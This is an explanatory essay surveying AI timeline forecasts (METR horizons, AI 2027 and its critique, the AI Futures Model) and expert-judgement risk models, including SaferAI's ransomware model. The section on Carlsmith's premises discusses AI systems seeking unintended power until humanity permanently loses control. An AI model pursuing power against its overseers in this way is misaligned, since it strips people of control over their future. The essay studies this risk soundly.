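In early 2026 an independent analyst re-examined METR's data with a Bayesian model from educational testing. Exam boards estimate every student's ability and every question's difficulty together, so that they can rate students fairly when some questions are harder than others. The analyst treated AI systems as the students and tasks as the questions. METR's curve treats tasks that take people the same amount of time as equally hard. The analyst's model allows their difficulty to vary, though tasks that take people longer are still harder on average.

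Tasks of the same length differed greatly in how hard they were for AI systems. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the factor was about 23.

The analyst then fitted four curves for progress over time: one with steady exponential growth in horizons, two that accelerate and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, each with a Brier score of 0.067, but their forecasts were very different. The curve that levels off almost never reached a horizon of one month. The accelerating curves gave an average date between mid-2030 and spring 2031 for an 80% horizon of 125 years, a very demanding threshold for automating coding. Steady growth gave an average date about 1.7 years later. A METR researcher suggested in reply that older results, going back to 2019, would favour steady or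 slightly accelerating growth. The analyst added those results, and the four curves still fitted almost equally well.

The analyst also pointed out that "80% horizon" can mean the task length at which an AI system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of typical difficulty, or on randomly chosen tasks. Suppose one-hour tasks come in three equally common types, and a system succeeds at them 95%, 80% and 20% of the time. It succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks of typical difficulty, but only 65% of the time on randomly chosen ones. METR had reported an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The re-analysis gave 21 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty and less than one minute for randomly chosen tasks.

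A statistician who works with METR agreed that the definition with randomly chosen tasks is right, but thought METR's figures were already close to it. METR's curve has no separate term for unusually hard tasks, so those tasks lower β instead. The statistician's own Bayesian model gave recent systems 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, whereas the re-analysis had made them much shorter. The gap likely arose because the re-analysis counted errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. The analyst accepted that this could explain it.

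METR's notes describe the 80% horizon as "kind of an afterthought". Because the curve has only two parameters, an AI system that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. The best-known timeline model relied on the 80% horizon.

### The AI 2027 timeline model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI systems become superintelligent in 2027. The project also published a timeline model to explain why it considered that year plausible. The model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

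The simpler of its two versions extended the trend in METR's 80% horizons. Its main inputs were:

- a current 80% horizon of 15 minutes
- a current doubling time of about 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months
- the horizon a superhuman coder would need, which one forecaster put at 1.5 months and another, Eli Lifland, at 10 years
- a 45% chance that growth in horizons would be faster than exponential, a 45% chance that it would be exponential and a 10% chance that it would be slower
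- the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, which started at about 1.1 times and rose to about 8.5 times by the time a superhuman coder arrived

The program ran a Monte Carlo simulation over most of these inputs. Each run calculated how much progress was still needed, then advanced one day at a time, with each day adding more progress as AI sped up research. With Lifland's inputs, the median date was August 2027.

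In the faster-than-exponential case, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The first took 4.5 months, the second about 4 months and the third about 3.6. The total time for n doublings was therefore:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This total never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings there are, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years, even if research doesn't speed up.

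### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. One striking point was that the starting horizon and the required horizon hardly affect the date given by the faster-than-exponential curve. The table shows this using the formula above, assuming 167 working hours in a month and ignoring any speed-up of research.

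| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Exponential growth | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

Making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the date by more than 13 years on the exponential curve but by only eight months on the other curve. Another reader ran the full simulation, which mixes the different curves, with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

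The size of the acceleration matters much more than the starting point. The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, after 64 months if it takes 7% less, and after 30 months if it takes 15% less. The original simulation used exactly 10% in every accelerating run. It also used a single value for the starting horizon, despite METR's wide error bars. Lifland added a range for the acceleration in an update soon after the model came out.

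A model that allows a range of values for the acceleration still assumes one form of curve. titotal fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. They fit almost equally well, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a time horizon of a few months. titotal also drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, that put the arrival of superhuman coders anywhere from less than a year away to never. The Bayesian re-analysis later reached a similar conclusion with a more formal method.

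When the model was run backwards, its formula for how much AI speeds up research gave a multiplier of about 1.1 for early 2025 but about 0.6 for 2022. Taken literally, the 2022 figure means that AI tools made researchers much slower than they would have been without AI. But one of the forecasters had estimated that AI made progress 3% to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024.

The authors preferred a more complicated version of the model, which first forecast when AI systems would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Their write-up showed a curve through past scores, with an upper limit that they had guessed. But instead of this curve, the code used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves, and one forecaster's most likely date was outside the curve's 80% range. The model also didn't produce the graph that the authors shared publicly and used to compare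 new AI systems with their forecast. Titotal's critique at first wrongly claimed that the authors had left the forecasters' dates out of the write-up, and titotal withdrew this after they pointed to the table that listed them.

### What the authors conceded and defended

*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project's full reply of December 2025, traces the strange figures for 2022 to a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the extra speed from AI, which is the speed-up minus one, but the program interpolated the speed-up itself. Halfway between speed-ups of 1.1 and 8.5, it gave √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06 instead of 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87, so research accelerated too early in the simulation.

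Fixing this bug alone moved the median nine months later. Another critic, Peter Johnson, had found further problems, and the authors had thought of a few improvements. With all the changes, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors paid titotal and Johnson $500 each and regard corrections of this size as normal in a young field, though the new median was about twice as far from the publication date as the old one.

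With the bug fixed, the faster-than-exponential curve fits past horizons much better. The authors say this was partly luck, because they hadn't run the model backwards before publishing it. If they had, they would have noticed the bug.

They rejected the criticism about starting values. In their view, the time a doubling takes depends on how capable AI systems already are, so someone who lowers the starting horizon should also raise the starting doubling time. For example, if the horizon is really 7.5 minutes, the next doubling should take 5 months and the 4.5-month doubling should come after it, which moves the whole forecast 5 months later. If the starting doubling time stays at 4.5 months, the same correction delays Lifland's 10-year threshold by less than one month.

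This is a reasonable answer, but it means that the starting horizon and the doubling time depend on each other. The program didn't include that dependence, so users who changed only the starting horizon got a misleading result with no warning. The authors also thought that adding uncertainty about the starting horizon would make little difference. That is true of the model as they wrote it, but less true if the doubling time has to change as well.

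Their main argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth must be faster than exponential at some point if such a system ever arrives. They also argue that long tasks rely on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over from one long task to another. Going from a 1,000-year horizon to a 2,000-year one should therefore take less progress than going from one minute to two. titotal doubted this, partly because AI systems can learn from many more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

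Even if the argument is correct, it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or how strong it is. Lifland tried to estimate its strength from his own experience of coding projects. Comparing tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks suggested that each doubling should be about 7% easier than the one before, while comparing weeks with years suggested 30%. He used 8% as his median in the next model, partly because 30% fitted past data badly.

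New measurements didn't settle how fast time horizons were growing. GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025, compared with 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The doubling time is about seven months if counted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February, which matches METR's long-run trend, or about four months if counted from the publication of AI 2027 in April, which matches the faster recent trend. After considering the critique, the AI 2027 forecasters concluded that they should have given faster-than-exponential growth a probability above their original 45%.

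titotal also objected that people shouldn't make life decisions with a model that has neither strong theory nor a good fit to data. The authors reply, much as Grace does about governments, that people can't avoid guessing: someone who goes to law school without thinking about AI is implicitly betting that it won't transform the profession soon. This is a good argument for having some probability in mind, but a poor one for trusting a particular model. A detailed model with the wrong curve could do more harm than an open guess if its graphs make readers too confident. The authors have since added a warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

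### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the earlier model. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power a developer would need to train an equally capable AI system using the training methods of a fixed date. Better training methods raise effective compute just as more chips do. In the original version, METR's trend determined how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. The simulation then calculated when developers would reach that level, with AI systems doing a growing share of the coding.

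The new model has no RE-Bench stage, and it starts in 2012 so that users can compare its output with the past. It put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did, largely because its authors now expected AI to speed up research less before then.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project changed several model inputs. Kokotajlo reduced the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because of Time Horizon 1.1 and results from newer AI systems. He also reduced the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Mainly because of these two changes, his median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland reduced his doubling time to 4.5 months, and his median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

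A simple exponential calculation shows how much each of Kokotajlo's two changes could matter. Going from an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, roughly that of Opus 4.6, to one of three working years takes 12.3 doublings, or 68 months at the old doubling time and 49 months at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one working year removes another six months. The shorter doubling time, which is partly a result of METR's choice of tasks, therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the change. The full model gives earlier dates than this calculation because it also allows for acceleration.

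Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about how strongly the trend will accelerate, which can change the forecast date enormously. More measurements of time horizon would not solve either problem. The August 2026 version, described in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added coding uplift and revenue as two other ways to estimate the effective compute needed.

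Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It equals 1 when AI gives no help, so the authors assume that the excess over 1 grows roughly exponentially. In a simplified version of the calculation, Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time of the excess at 5 months, and the uplift from an Automated Coder at 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Uplift would then reach the Automated Coder level in May 2028.

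The final threshold matters less here than it does with time horizons, since raising it from 20 to 32 adds only three or four months. The current value is harder to determine. METR's study found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In a survey at Anthropic, employees estimated about 4. The same calculation gives a date in spring 2030 when it starts from 1.04 and September 2027 when it starts from 4. Uplift is closer than time horizon to what the forecasters want to know, but they currently have less reliable measurements of it.

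The revenue check relates the leading AI company's revenue to an index of AI capabilities and extends the curve. It then requires a guess at how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he took as a reason to be slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate teams, because the same person chose the inputs for every method and all three rely on the same simulation of growth in effective compute. The authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs. Lifland did look at the results of the simplified uplift calculation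 before choosing his inputs.

The three authors' overall forecasts for the Automated Coder were still far apart, as the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shows.

| Forecaster | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

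The forecasters use the same model, but their forecasts differ because they choose different inputs and adjust its output differently. Lifland moves his forecast later to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He did the same in 2025, when his own median was 2030 and the AI 2027 model he preferred gave December 2028. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

The August update also clarified what the forecasts mean. The group's documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government regulation, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. All of them now forecast what would happen if AI progressed as fast as is technically feasible. This change could explain a small part of the difference between an older forecast and a newer one. The AI Futures Project published another update in November 2026, which a later section covers.

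### What the checks cost and what they missed

titotal did the work in spare time on a program of about 300 lines, and the resulting article was almost as long as the write-up it examined. The authors took six months to publish their full reply. By then they had nearly finished the next model, so the critique did more to improve the successor than to correct the forecast that people had been reading.

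The AI 2027 authors said that hundreds of people had reviewed their scenario before publication, though not all of them saw the whole text, yet the interpolation bug remained. Publishing the code didn't guarantee that readers would find the problems either. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that its author had explored the code before titotal's critique appeared and had set the chance of faster-than-exponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious. The author still hadn't noticed how strangely the curve behaved, or many of the other problems.

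Because the model's code was open, titotal could run the model backwards, compare it with the write-up, and show that the published graph did not come from that code. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi praised titotal for sharing the code behind the critique's graphs and for letting the AI 2027 authors comment on the critique.

The spreadsheet researchers would call the bug a "Eureka" error, because once titotal had pointed out the impossible figures for 2022, the modelers could find the cause and correct it. The shape of the growth curve was a "Cassandra" problem, because both sides studied the same data and arguments and ended up further apart.

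METR's public data made the Bayesian re-analysis possible, but it gave only one average human time for each task, so the analyst couldn't properly separate errors in the estimated task lengths from real differences in difficulty. METR's own study of those errors used the individual times. METR also keeps most of the tasks private. Publishing more of them would let other people check the estimated lengths, but would also make it easier for developers to train AI systems on the test.

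## AI risk models built from expert judgement

Timeline models can start from measured trends such as METR's. Fewer measurements exist for models of the harm AI might do, so their builders get most of the inputs by asking people. The simplest of these models is an argument with six premises, and one of the most detailed requires each expert to give fifty estimates.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which first appeared in 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith considered whether AI systems might permanently take power away from humanity by 2070. He focused on systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks such as research or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how power would help them. He divided the argument into premises and gave each one a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

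| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
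| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is sensitive to modest changes in the inputs. If the first five probabilities were each ten percentage points higher, the product would be 12%; if each were ten points lower, it would be 1.8%. In May 2022 Carlsmith wrote that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. Adding eight points to each of the first five would raise the product above 10%, and few people could say with confidence that their own estimate was 48% rather than 40%.

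Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks arguments like this commit what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His colleague Nate Soares made the same complaint about Carlsmith's report. They argue that anyone who divides an event into enough stages can make it look unlikely. Yudkowsky's example is a 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, which listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gives 1/64, or about 2%, and Trump won. One surprising result can't show that 2% was wrong, but the suspected mistake is using 50% for every stage. If Trump had survived five stages, a sensible forecaster would have concluded that he was stronger than expected and given him much more than 50% at the sixth.

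Caution about extreme numbers can have a similar effect. Someone who is practically certain of a premise may still write 90%, and six premises at 90% multiply to only 53%. A chain of premises also covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith's product is the probability of a catastrophe in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have, so it leaves out catastrophes in which people deliberately use AI to seize power.

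Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each is conditional on the earlier premises, as Carlsmith's are. The objection is therefore about whether people can imagine the earlier premises being true and adjust their later estimates enough. Direct estimates have problems too, since people tend to overestimate the probability that several things all happen. And direct estimates of AI risk are not always higher. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a median probability of 0.38%, far below Carlsmith's 5%, although extinction is a narrower outcome than losing power.

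People can test their own chain of premises by merging some of them and estimating the probability of the combined event directly. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises together have a probability of 0.65 × 0.4, or 26%. Someone who accepts both numbers but directly estimates the combined event at 40% has contradicted themselves. Another test is to build a chain for the opposite outcome. Suppose humanity keeps control only if researchers find a reliable way to control AI systems, every leading developer uses it, and nobody removes it afterwards. At 70% each, the chance of keeping control is 34%, which leaves 66% for losing it. Anyone who finds both chains plausible has learned that their answer depends on which chain they use.

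Experiments don't settle the dispute. The earlier study of compound events found calculated forecasts no better calibrated than direct ones. That gives little reason to trust long chains, but it doesn't show that they err in one direction.

### MTAIR and disagreement about structure

Six premises can't represent much of the debate behind them. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project tried to map that debate in Analytica, a diagram-based modelling package. The project grew out of Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's 2019 diagram of the main hypotheses in arguments about AI safety, and the team published a summary report in 2022.

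The team added an argument to the model by making its conclusion and the reasons for and against it into nodes, then drawing arrows from the reasons to the conclusion. For example, the node "Progress will be sudden once AI reaches human level" might have arrows from a node about whether AI systems can improve themselves and another about whether human evolution is a good guide to machine intelligence. Each node can have a formula or a table of probabilities, as in a Bayesian network. Separate modules cover topics such as the routes to human-level AI, the speed of later progress and the ways people could lose control.

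The team found that experts disagreed about this structure before they estimated any probabilities. For example, one expert might believe that sudden progress is dangerous because it leaves no time to correct mistakes, while another believes that the mistakes will be visible in advance however fast progress is. Only the first view requires an arrow from speed to catastrophe. If a modeller draws the arrow anyway and averages the two experts' conditional probabilities, the model represents neither view. Averaging also hides the most useful finding, that the experts should be arguing about whether mistakes will be visible in advance.

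The 2022 report maps the debate first and gives no overall probability to compare with Carlsmith's. It is therefore more useful for finding where people disagree than for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

### A ransomware model, step by step

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, took a more practical approach by choosing narrow scenarios, fixing the structure of the models themselves and asking experts only for numbers. Murray and colleagues' general method multiplies the frequency of attacks by their probability of success and the damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving access) to espionage by the most capable states. The nine are a small sample of the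 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and attack type.

One of the nine models concerns ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a company's files and demand payment for the key. The attackers are a syndicate of about ten people who have about $1 million in resources and rent their software from a larger gang. They break in through flaws that the victim hasn't patched, copy the data before encrypting it, and threaten to publish it. They target companies with 75 to 250 employees and hope for an average ransom of about $100,000.

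The modellers first estimated the risk in a world where AI gives criminals no useful help. They had no direct count of the relevant syndicates, so they started from the number of ransomware affiliates. They assumed that the three biggest ransomware gangs have 150 affiliates each and that five others have 50 each, for a total of 700. They then assumed that about 200 of these are ten-person syndicates, that 40% of those attack companies of the right size, that 40% of the remainder combine encryption with data theft, and that 29% of the rest get in through unpatched flaws. That leaves about nine syndicates, which they rounded to ten, with a 90% range from 1 to 40.

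This calculation implicitly assumes that whether a syndicate combines encryption with data theft is independent of how well equipped it is. The 40% figure for this tactic comes from ransomware attacks in general, but the modellers also describe the tactic as harder and more typical of well-equipped syndicates like the one in the scenario, so the right figure for these syndicates is probably higher. At 80%, there would be about 19 of them. The modellers' range includes that number, but their most likely value doesn't account for the higher percentage.

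The modellers estimated the number of attacks by imagining how the syndicate spends its time. If half of all attempts fail after one day, a quarter fail after five days and a quarter take ten, the average attempt takes 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.25 days. Six people could then make about six attempts a week, which the modellers thought was too many for such a small organisation. They halved the rate, giving about 150 attempts a year. Historical data gave an estimate of 350, and they settled on a most likely value of 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

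Each attempt must then pass through a series of steps taken from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. The table shows the baseline for the six steps where the modellers later asked about AI's effect. They left out any step that already succeeds at least 85% of the time, because AI can't improve it much.

| Step | Baseline probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 30% |
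| Gain higher access rights | 70% | 21% |
| Move to other computers | 65% | 14% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% | 11% |
| Obtain a ransom | 30% | 3.3% |

With ten syndicates making 200 attempts each, these values imply at most about 66 ransoms a year, or six or seven per syndicate. The modellers estimated from court cases and counts of victims that a ransomware affiliate makes about three to six successful attacks a year, which provides a rough check. The figures agree fairly well if "successful" means the victim paid. If it means only that the attackers encrypted the files, the model gives up to 22 a year per syndicate, several times too many. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the modellers used the same records to choose the number of attempts.

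Each baseline model had one reviewer, a cybersecurity specialist. Murray and colleagues tested one of these reviewers by changing three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This test is a small version of the planted-error experiments on spreadsheets, and running one is a good habit for any modelling team. But one reviewer and three errors are too few to establish a detection rate, and the test only used errors in numbers he could see and didn't check whether he would notice a missing step.

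### From a test score to a probability

The modellers then had to estimate how AI changes these numbers. Nobody has measured how much a given AI system helps real ransomware gangs, so they used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that an AI system must find, exploit or repair. The modellers ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and picked five, from easy to hard.

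The modellers then asked experts to suppose that a particular task was the hardest one an AI system could reliably do, and to estimate, for example, how likely the syndicate would be to get into the network if it had that system. With ten inputs and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to answer 50 questions. The group followed the IDEA protocol, and the experts also stated how confident they were that the truth lay between their lowest and highest plausible values. The modellers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

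The weakest step is the inference from solving hacking puzzles to committing crimes. Many of the experts found it hard to say what skill at the puzzles implies about extracting a ransom. Some pointed out that earlier AI systems that were good at coding were usually good at writing and persuasion too, but that newer training methods have weakened this connection. Others thought that company policy and professional negotiators would matter more than the quality of the threats.

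Experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI system became more capable. Part of the reason may be that probabilities can't exceed 1, while an estimate of the number of attackers has no upper limit. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline for a world without AI, and for one input another expert gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has some reason to give a wider range, but the correlation between distance from the group and width of range averaged only 0.38.

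Murray and colleagues turned each answer into a distribution. For probabilities they used the beta distribution, a flexible curve confined to values between 0 and 1. For quantities they used a relative of it called PERT, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its mean is:

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

The mean can be far from the most likely value. For the number of syndicates, a curve from 0 to 70 that peaks at 10 has a 95th percentile of about 40, as the modellers wanted. Its mean is (0 + 4 × 10 + 70) / 6, or about 18. Expected damage depends on the mean, so the upper end of an expert's range can matter as much as the best guess.

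The best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine models but, oddly, lowered it in the models of espionage and of ransomware against large companies. Human experts had estimated the effects of AI only for the ransomware model described here. For the other eight, the modellers used a language model to simulate five experts, as the next section describes. The language model sometimes predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. It also tended to replace wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones. If the range for the number of syndicates shrank from 0–70 to 5–15 while the most likely value stayed at 10, the mean would fall from 18 to 10, and the risk model would show a large drop in risk.

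### How the ransomware model handles dependence

The experts estimated the probability of each step assuming that the previous one had succeeded. Murray and colleagues argue that conditioning on the previous step is enough, because an attack that fails at any step fails altogether. This is true if experts take "the previous step succeeded" to mean that all the earlier steps did too. If they consider only the previous step, they miss the evidence of the attackers' skill that the earlier successes provide.

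The earlier example of an AI system that is either strong or weak, with a 0.9 or a 0.1 chance of success at every step, shows how much this can matter. With six steps instead of three, the true probability of completing them all is about 0.27. Someone who uses 0.5 for the first step and 0.82 for each later step, which is the correct probability given only that the previous step succeeded, gets 0.19, about 30% too low. With three steps, the same shortcut gives a result only 8% too low.

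The model captures another kind of dependence by making the benchmark score a shared parent of many inputs. If the AI system is more capable, all the estimates that depend on the score can move together. The attackers' own skill isn't a separate parent, although the scenario limits its range by specifying one kind of syndicate. The model also omits the link between success rates and the number of attackers.

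The simulation sensibly takes all the inputs for each Monte Carlo run from one randomly chosen expert, so a run based on an expert who is pessimistic about everything uses that person's pessimistic estimates throughout. The essay-contest simulation described earlier lost this connection between one person's answers by mixing answers from different people. But the program still draws each input separately from the expert's answers. A run can therefore combine the expert's highest plausible number of attackers with the lowest plausible success rate, even if the expert would consider that combination absurd.

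The output is a distribution for the expected damage per year. It reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average, not how much damage could vary from year to year. An insurer or a government may care more about the chance of a year with $10 billion of damage, and estimating that would need a separate model of extreme losses. The modellers also assumed that defenders don't respond to AI and that criminals can get around any safeguards on it. Both assumptions raise the estimates. The model also leaves out new kinds of attack, which lowers them, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

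Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They consider comparisons more useful, such as which part of an attack AI helps most. They make these comparisons by dividing the increase in risk among the inputs, in proportion to the logarithm of each input's increase. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled the success rate, the success rate would account for two-thirds of the increase, because it contributed two of the three doublings in risk. No single factor dominated across the nine models, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest. Even these comparisons depend on the estimates being equally good for every input. The experts disagreed more about quantities, which suggests that the estimates aren't equally good.

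### Thresholds and bands

Judging whether expected damage is too high requires a limit as well as an estimate, and AI companies have tried to define such limits in their safety policies. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compared these policies as they stood in late 2025 and found that most described what an AI system can do instead of how much harm would follow. Microsoft's "high" level, for example, applied when a model gave "meaningful uplift" to attackers of low to medium skill. The start-up Magic came closer to a measurable limit by using a tenfold cut in the cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. Meta started with harmful outcomes, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company, and worked back to the abilities needed to cause them.

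The researchers want thresholds that are quantitative and allow for uncertainty, and they propose using Bayesian networks to calculate whether an AI system has crossed one. The network's output is meant to trigger a response such as an audit or a pause in deployment. They illustrate the idea with phishing but don't propose a definitive threshold. Jackson and colleagues later compared this approach with SaferAI's. They found that SaferAI's models follow particular attacks in detail, while the threshold network represents the wider system of causes, including defences.

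An invented example shows how such a network could use evidence. Suppose a regulator requires an audit if the probability that an AI system greatly increases successful phishing exceeds 50%. Before any tests, experts put it at 20%. A dangerous system would fail a certain safety test 80% of the time, and a harmless one would fail it 30% of the time. If the system fails, Bayes' rule gives:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.16 / 0.40 = 40%

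If the system then fails a second test with the same error rates, and the two tests' errors are independent, the probability rises to 64% and the audit goes ahead. But if the second test is a close copy of the first, the probability stays near 40%. Whether the company faces an audit depends on an assumption about how the tests are related. This is a serious concern for AI because many benchmarks contain similar tasks and developers may train their systems on several of them. A network with one node for each test and no link between them would count every new benchmark as independent evidence.

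Some researchers doubt that anyone can give meaningful point probabilities for such events. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) instead ask assessors to choose probability bands, each spanning roughly a factor of ten. They argue that precise probabilities need records of past failures, which don't exist for new or very rare kinds of harm. Engineers can test an electrical transformer or a circuit breaker and combine the failure rates, but an AI system doesn't divide into parts like these, and it may fail in ways its designers never considered.

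Their framework combines likelihood bands with severity bands, which run from marginal harm to global catastrophe, in a matrix with ten levels of risk. The assessor works through a list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, asks how each could lead to harm, and records the evidence and assumptions behind every rating. A workbook collects the ratings into a report card. This search covers much more than nine hand-picked cyberattacks, and it could find routes to harm that a detailed model leaves out. Jackson and colleagues regard the framework as a foundation that both kinds of quantitative model could build on.

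Probability bands reflect how little people know, but they don't remove the problems of combining judgements. If three independent steps each have a probability of success between 1% and 10%, the probability that all three succeed is between 0.0001% and 0.1%, a thousandfold range. If the steps always succeed or fail together, it could be as high as 10%. Bands can also separate similar estimates and group very different ones. With a boundary at 10%, estimates of 9% and 11% fall into different bands, while 11% and 90% could share one. An assessor whose estimate is just above a boundary can avoid the higher rating by lowering the estimate slightly.

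### What the modellers' workshop recommended

Developers of several of these methods were among 22 experts at a workshop whose conclusions Jackson and colleagues published in 2026. They found that most current models assume independence. Adding dependencies makes a model more realistic, but someone has to guess a number for each one, and the added uncertainty may cancel out the benefit. Many participants were sceptical of very detailed models for this reason.

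Data on outcomes would help modellers choose, but such data are scarce even in cybersecurity, where reports of the same losses can differ widely. Official lists of software flaws usually don't record whether attackers used AI. As criminals adopt AI for ordinary work, researchers will also find it harder to learn how often attacks would succeed without it, which is the baseline SaferAI's method starts from. Trials that give some volunteers AI and others none may eventually be the only way to estimate this baseline.

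Participants broadly expected the field to need several models. A model for deciding whether a system has crossed a threshold should be clear, and conservative near that threshold. A model for choosing between safeguards must represent how each safeguard works. Models that give different estimates of total damage may still rank the safeguards in the same order. Similarly, the teams at the ammonia plant agreed more on which accidents mattered than on how often they would happen.

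Jackson and colleagues suggest averaging the models' results, as weather forecasters do. The version they cite weights each model by how well it has predicted past weather. Modellers of AI catastrophes have no such record, so the weights would be another expert judgement. An average could also hide the reason for a disagreement, as it would have in the MTAIR project. Publishing the separate results alongside the average would avoid that.

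Participants wanted modellers to log the assumptions behind each model and to update them when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, rather than on a fixed date. For example, the "current" AI systems in the ransomware model could do 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks, but those scores date from October 2025 and can become outdated as new systems are released.

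Workshop participants also wanted independent reviewers. An organisation that helps a company build a risk model shouldn't later audit it. Some participants thought developers should produce at least the basic model and let outsiders challenge it with their own information. Outsiders can do this only if they can see the assumptions, but publishing a detailed model of an attack might help attackers. As a compromise, the workshop suggested publishing general results and sharing sensitive details only with trusted technical bodies. In SaferAI's ransomware baseline, full disclosure lets a reviewer see the questionable 40% and the shortcut from step to step, which a single published total would have hidden.

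Participants were less sure who should bring the models together. They discussed a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which draws on many independently built models. But that panel works by consensus, which has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. AI companies would have similar reasons to prefer low estimates of their own systems' risks.

### What the law requires

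The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its commitments on risk modelling apply to providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Under Measure 3.3, signatories commit to modelling each systemic risk they identify, using methods that are at least "state of the art". Under a separate measure, they commit to estimating how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.

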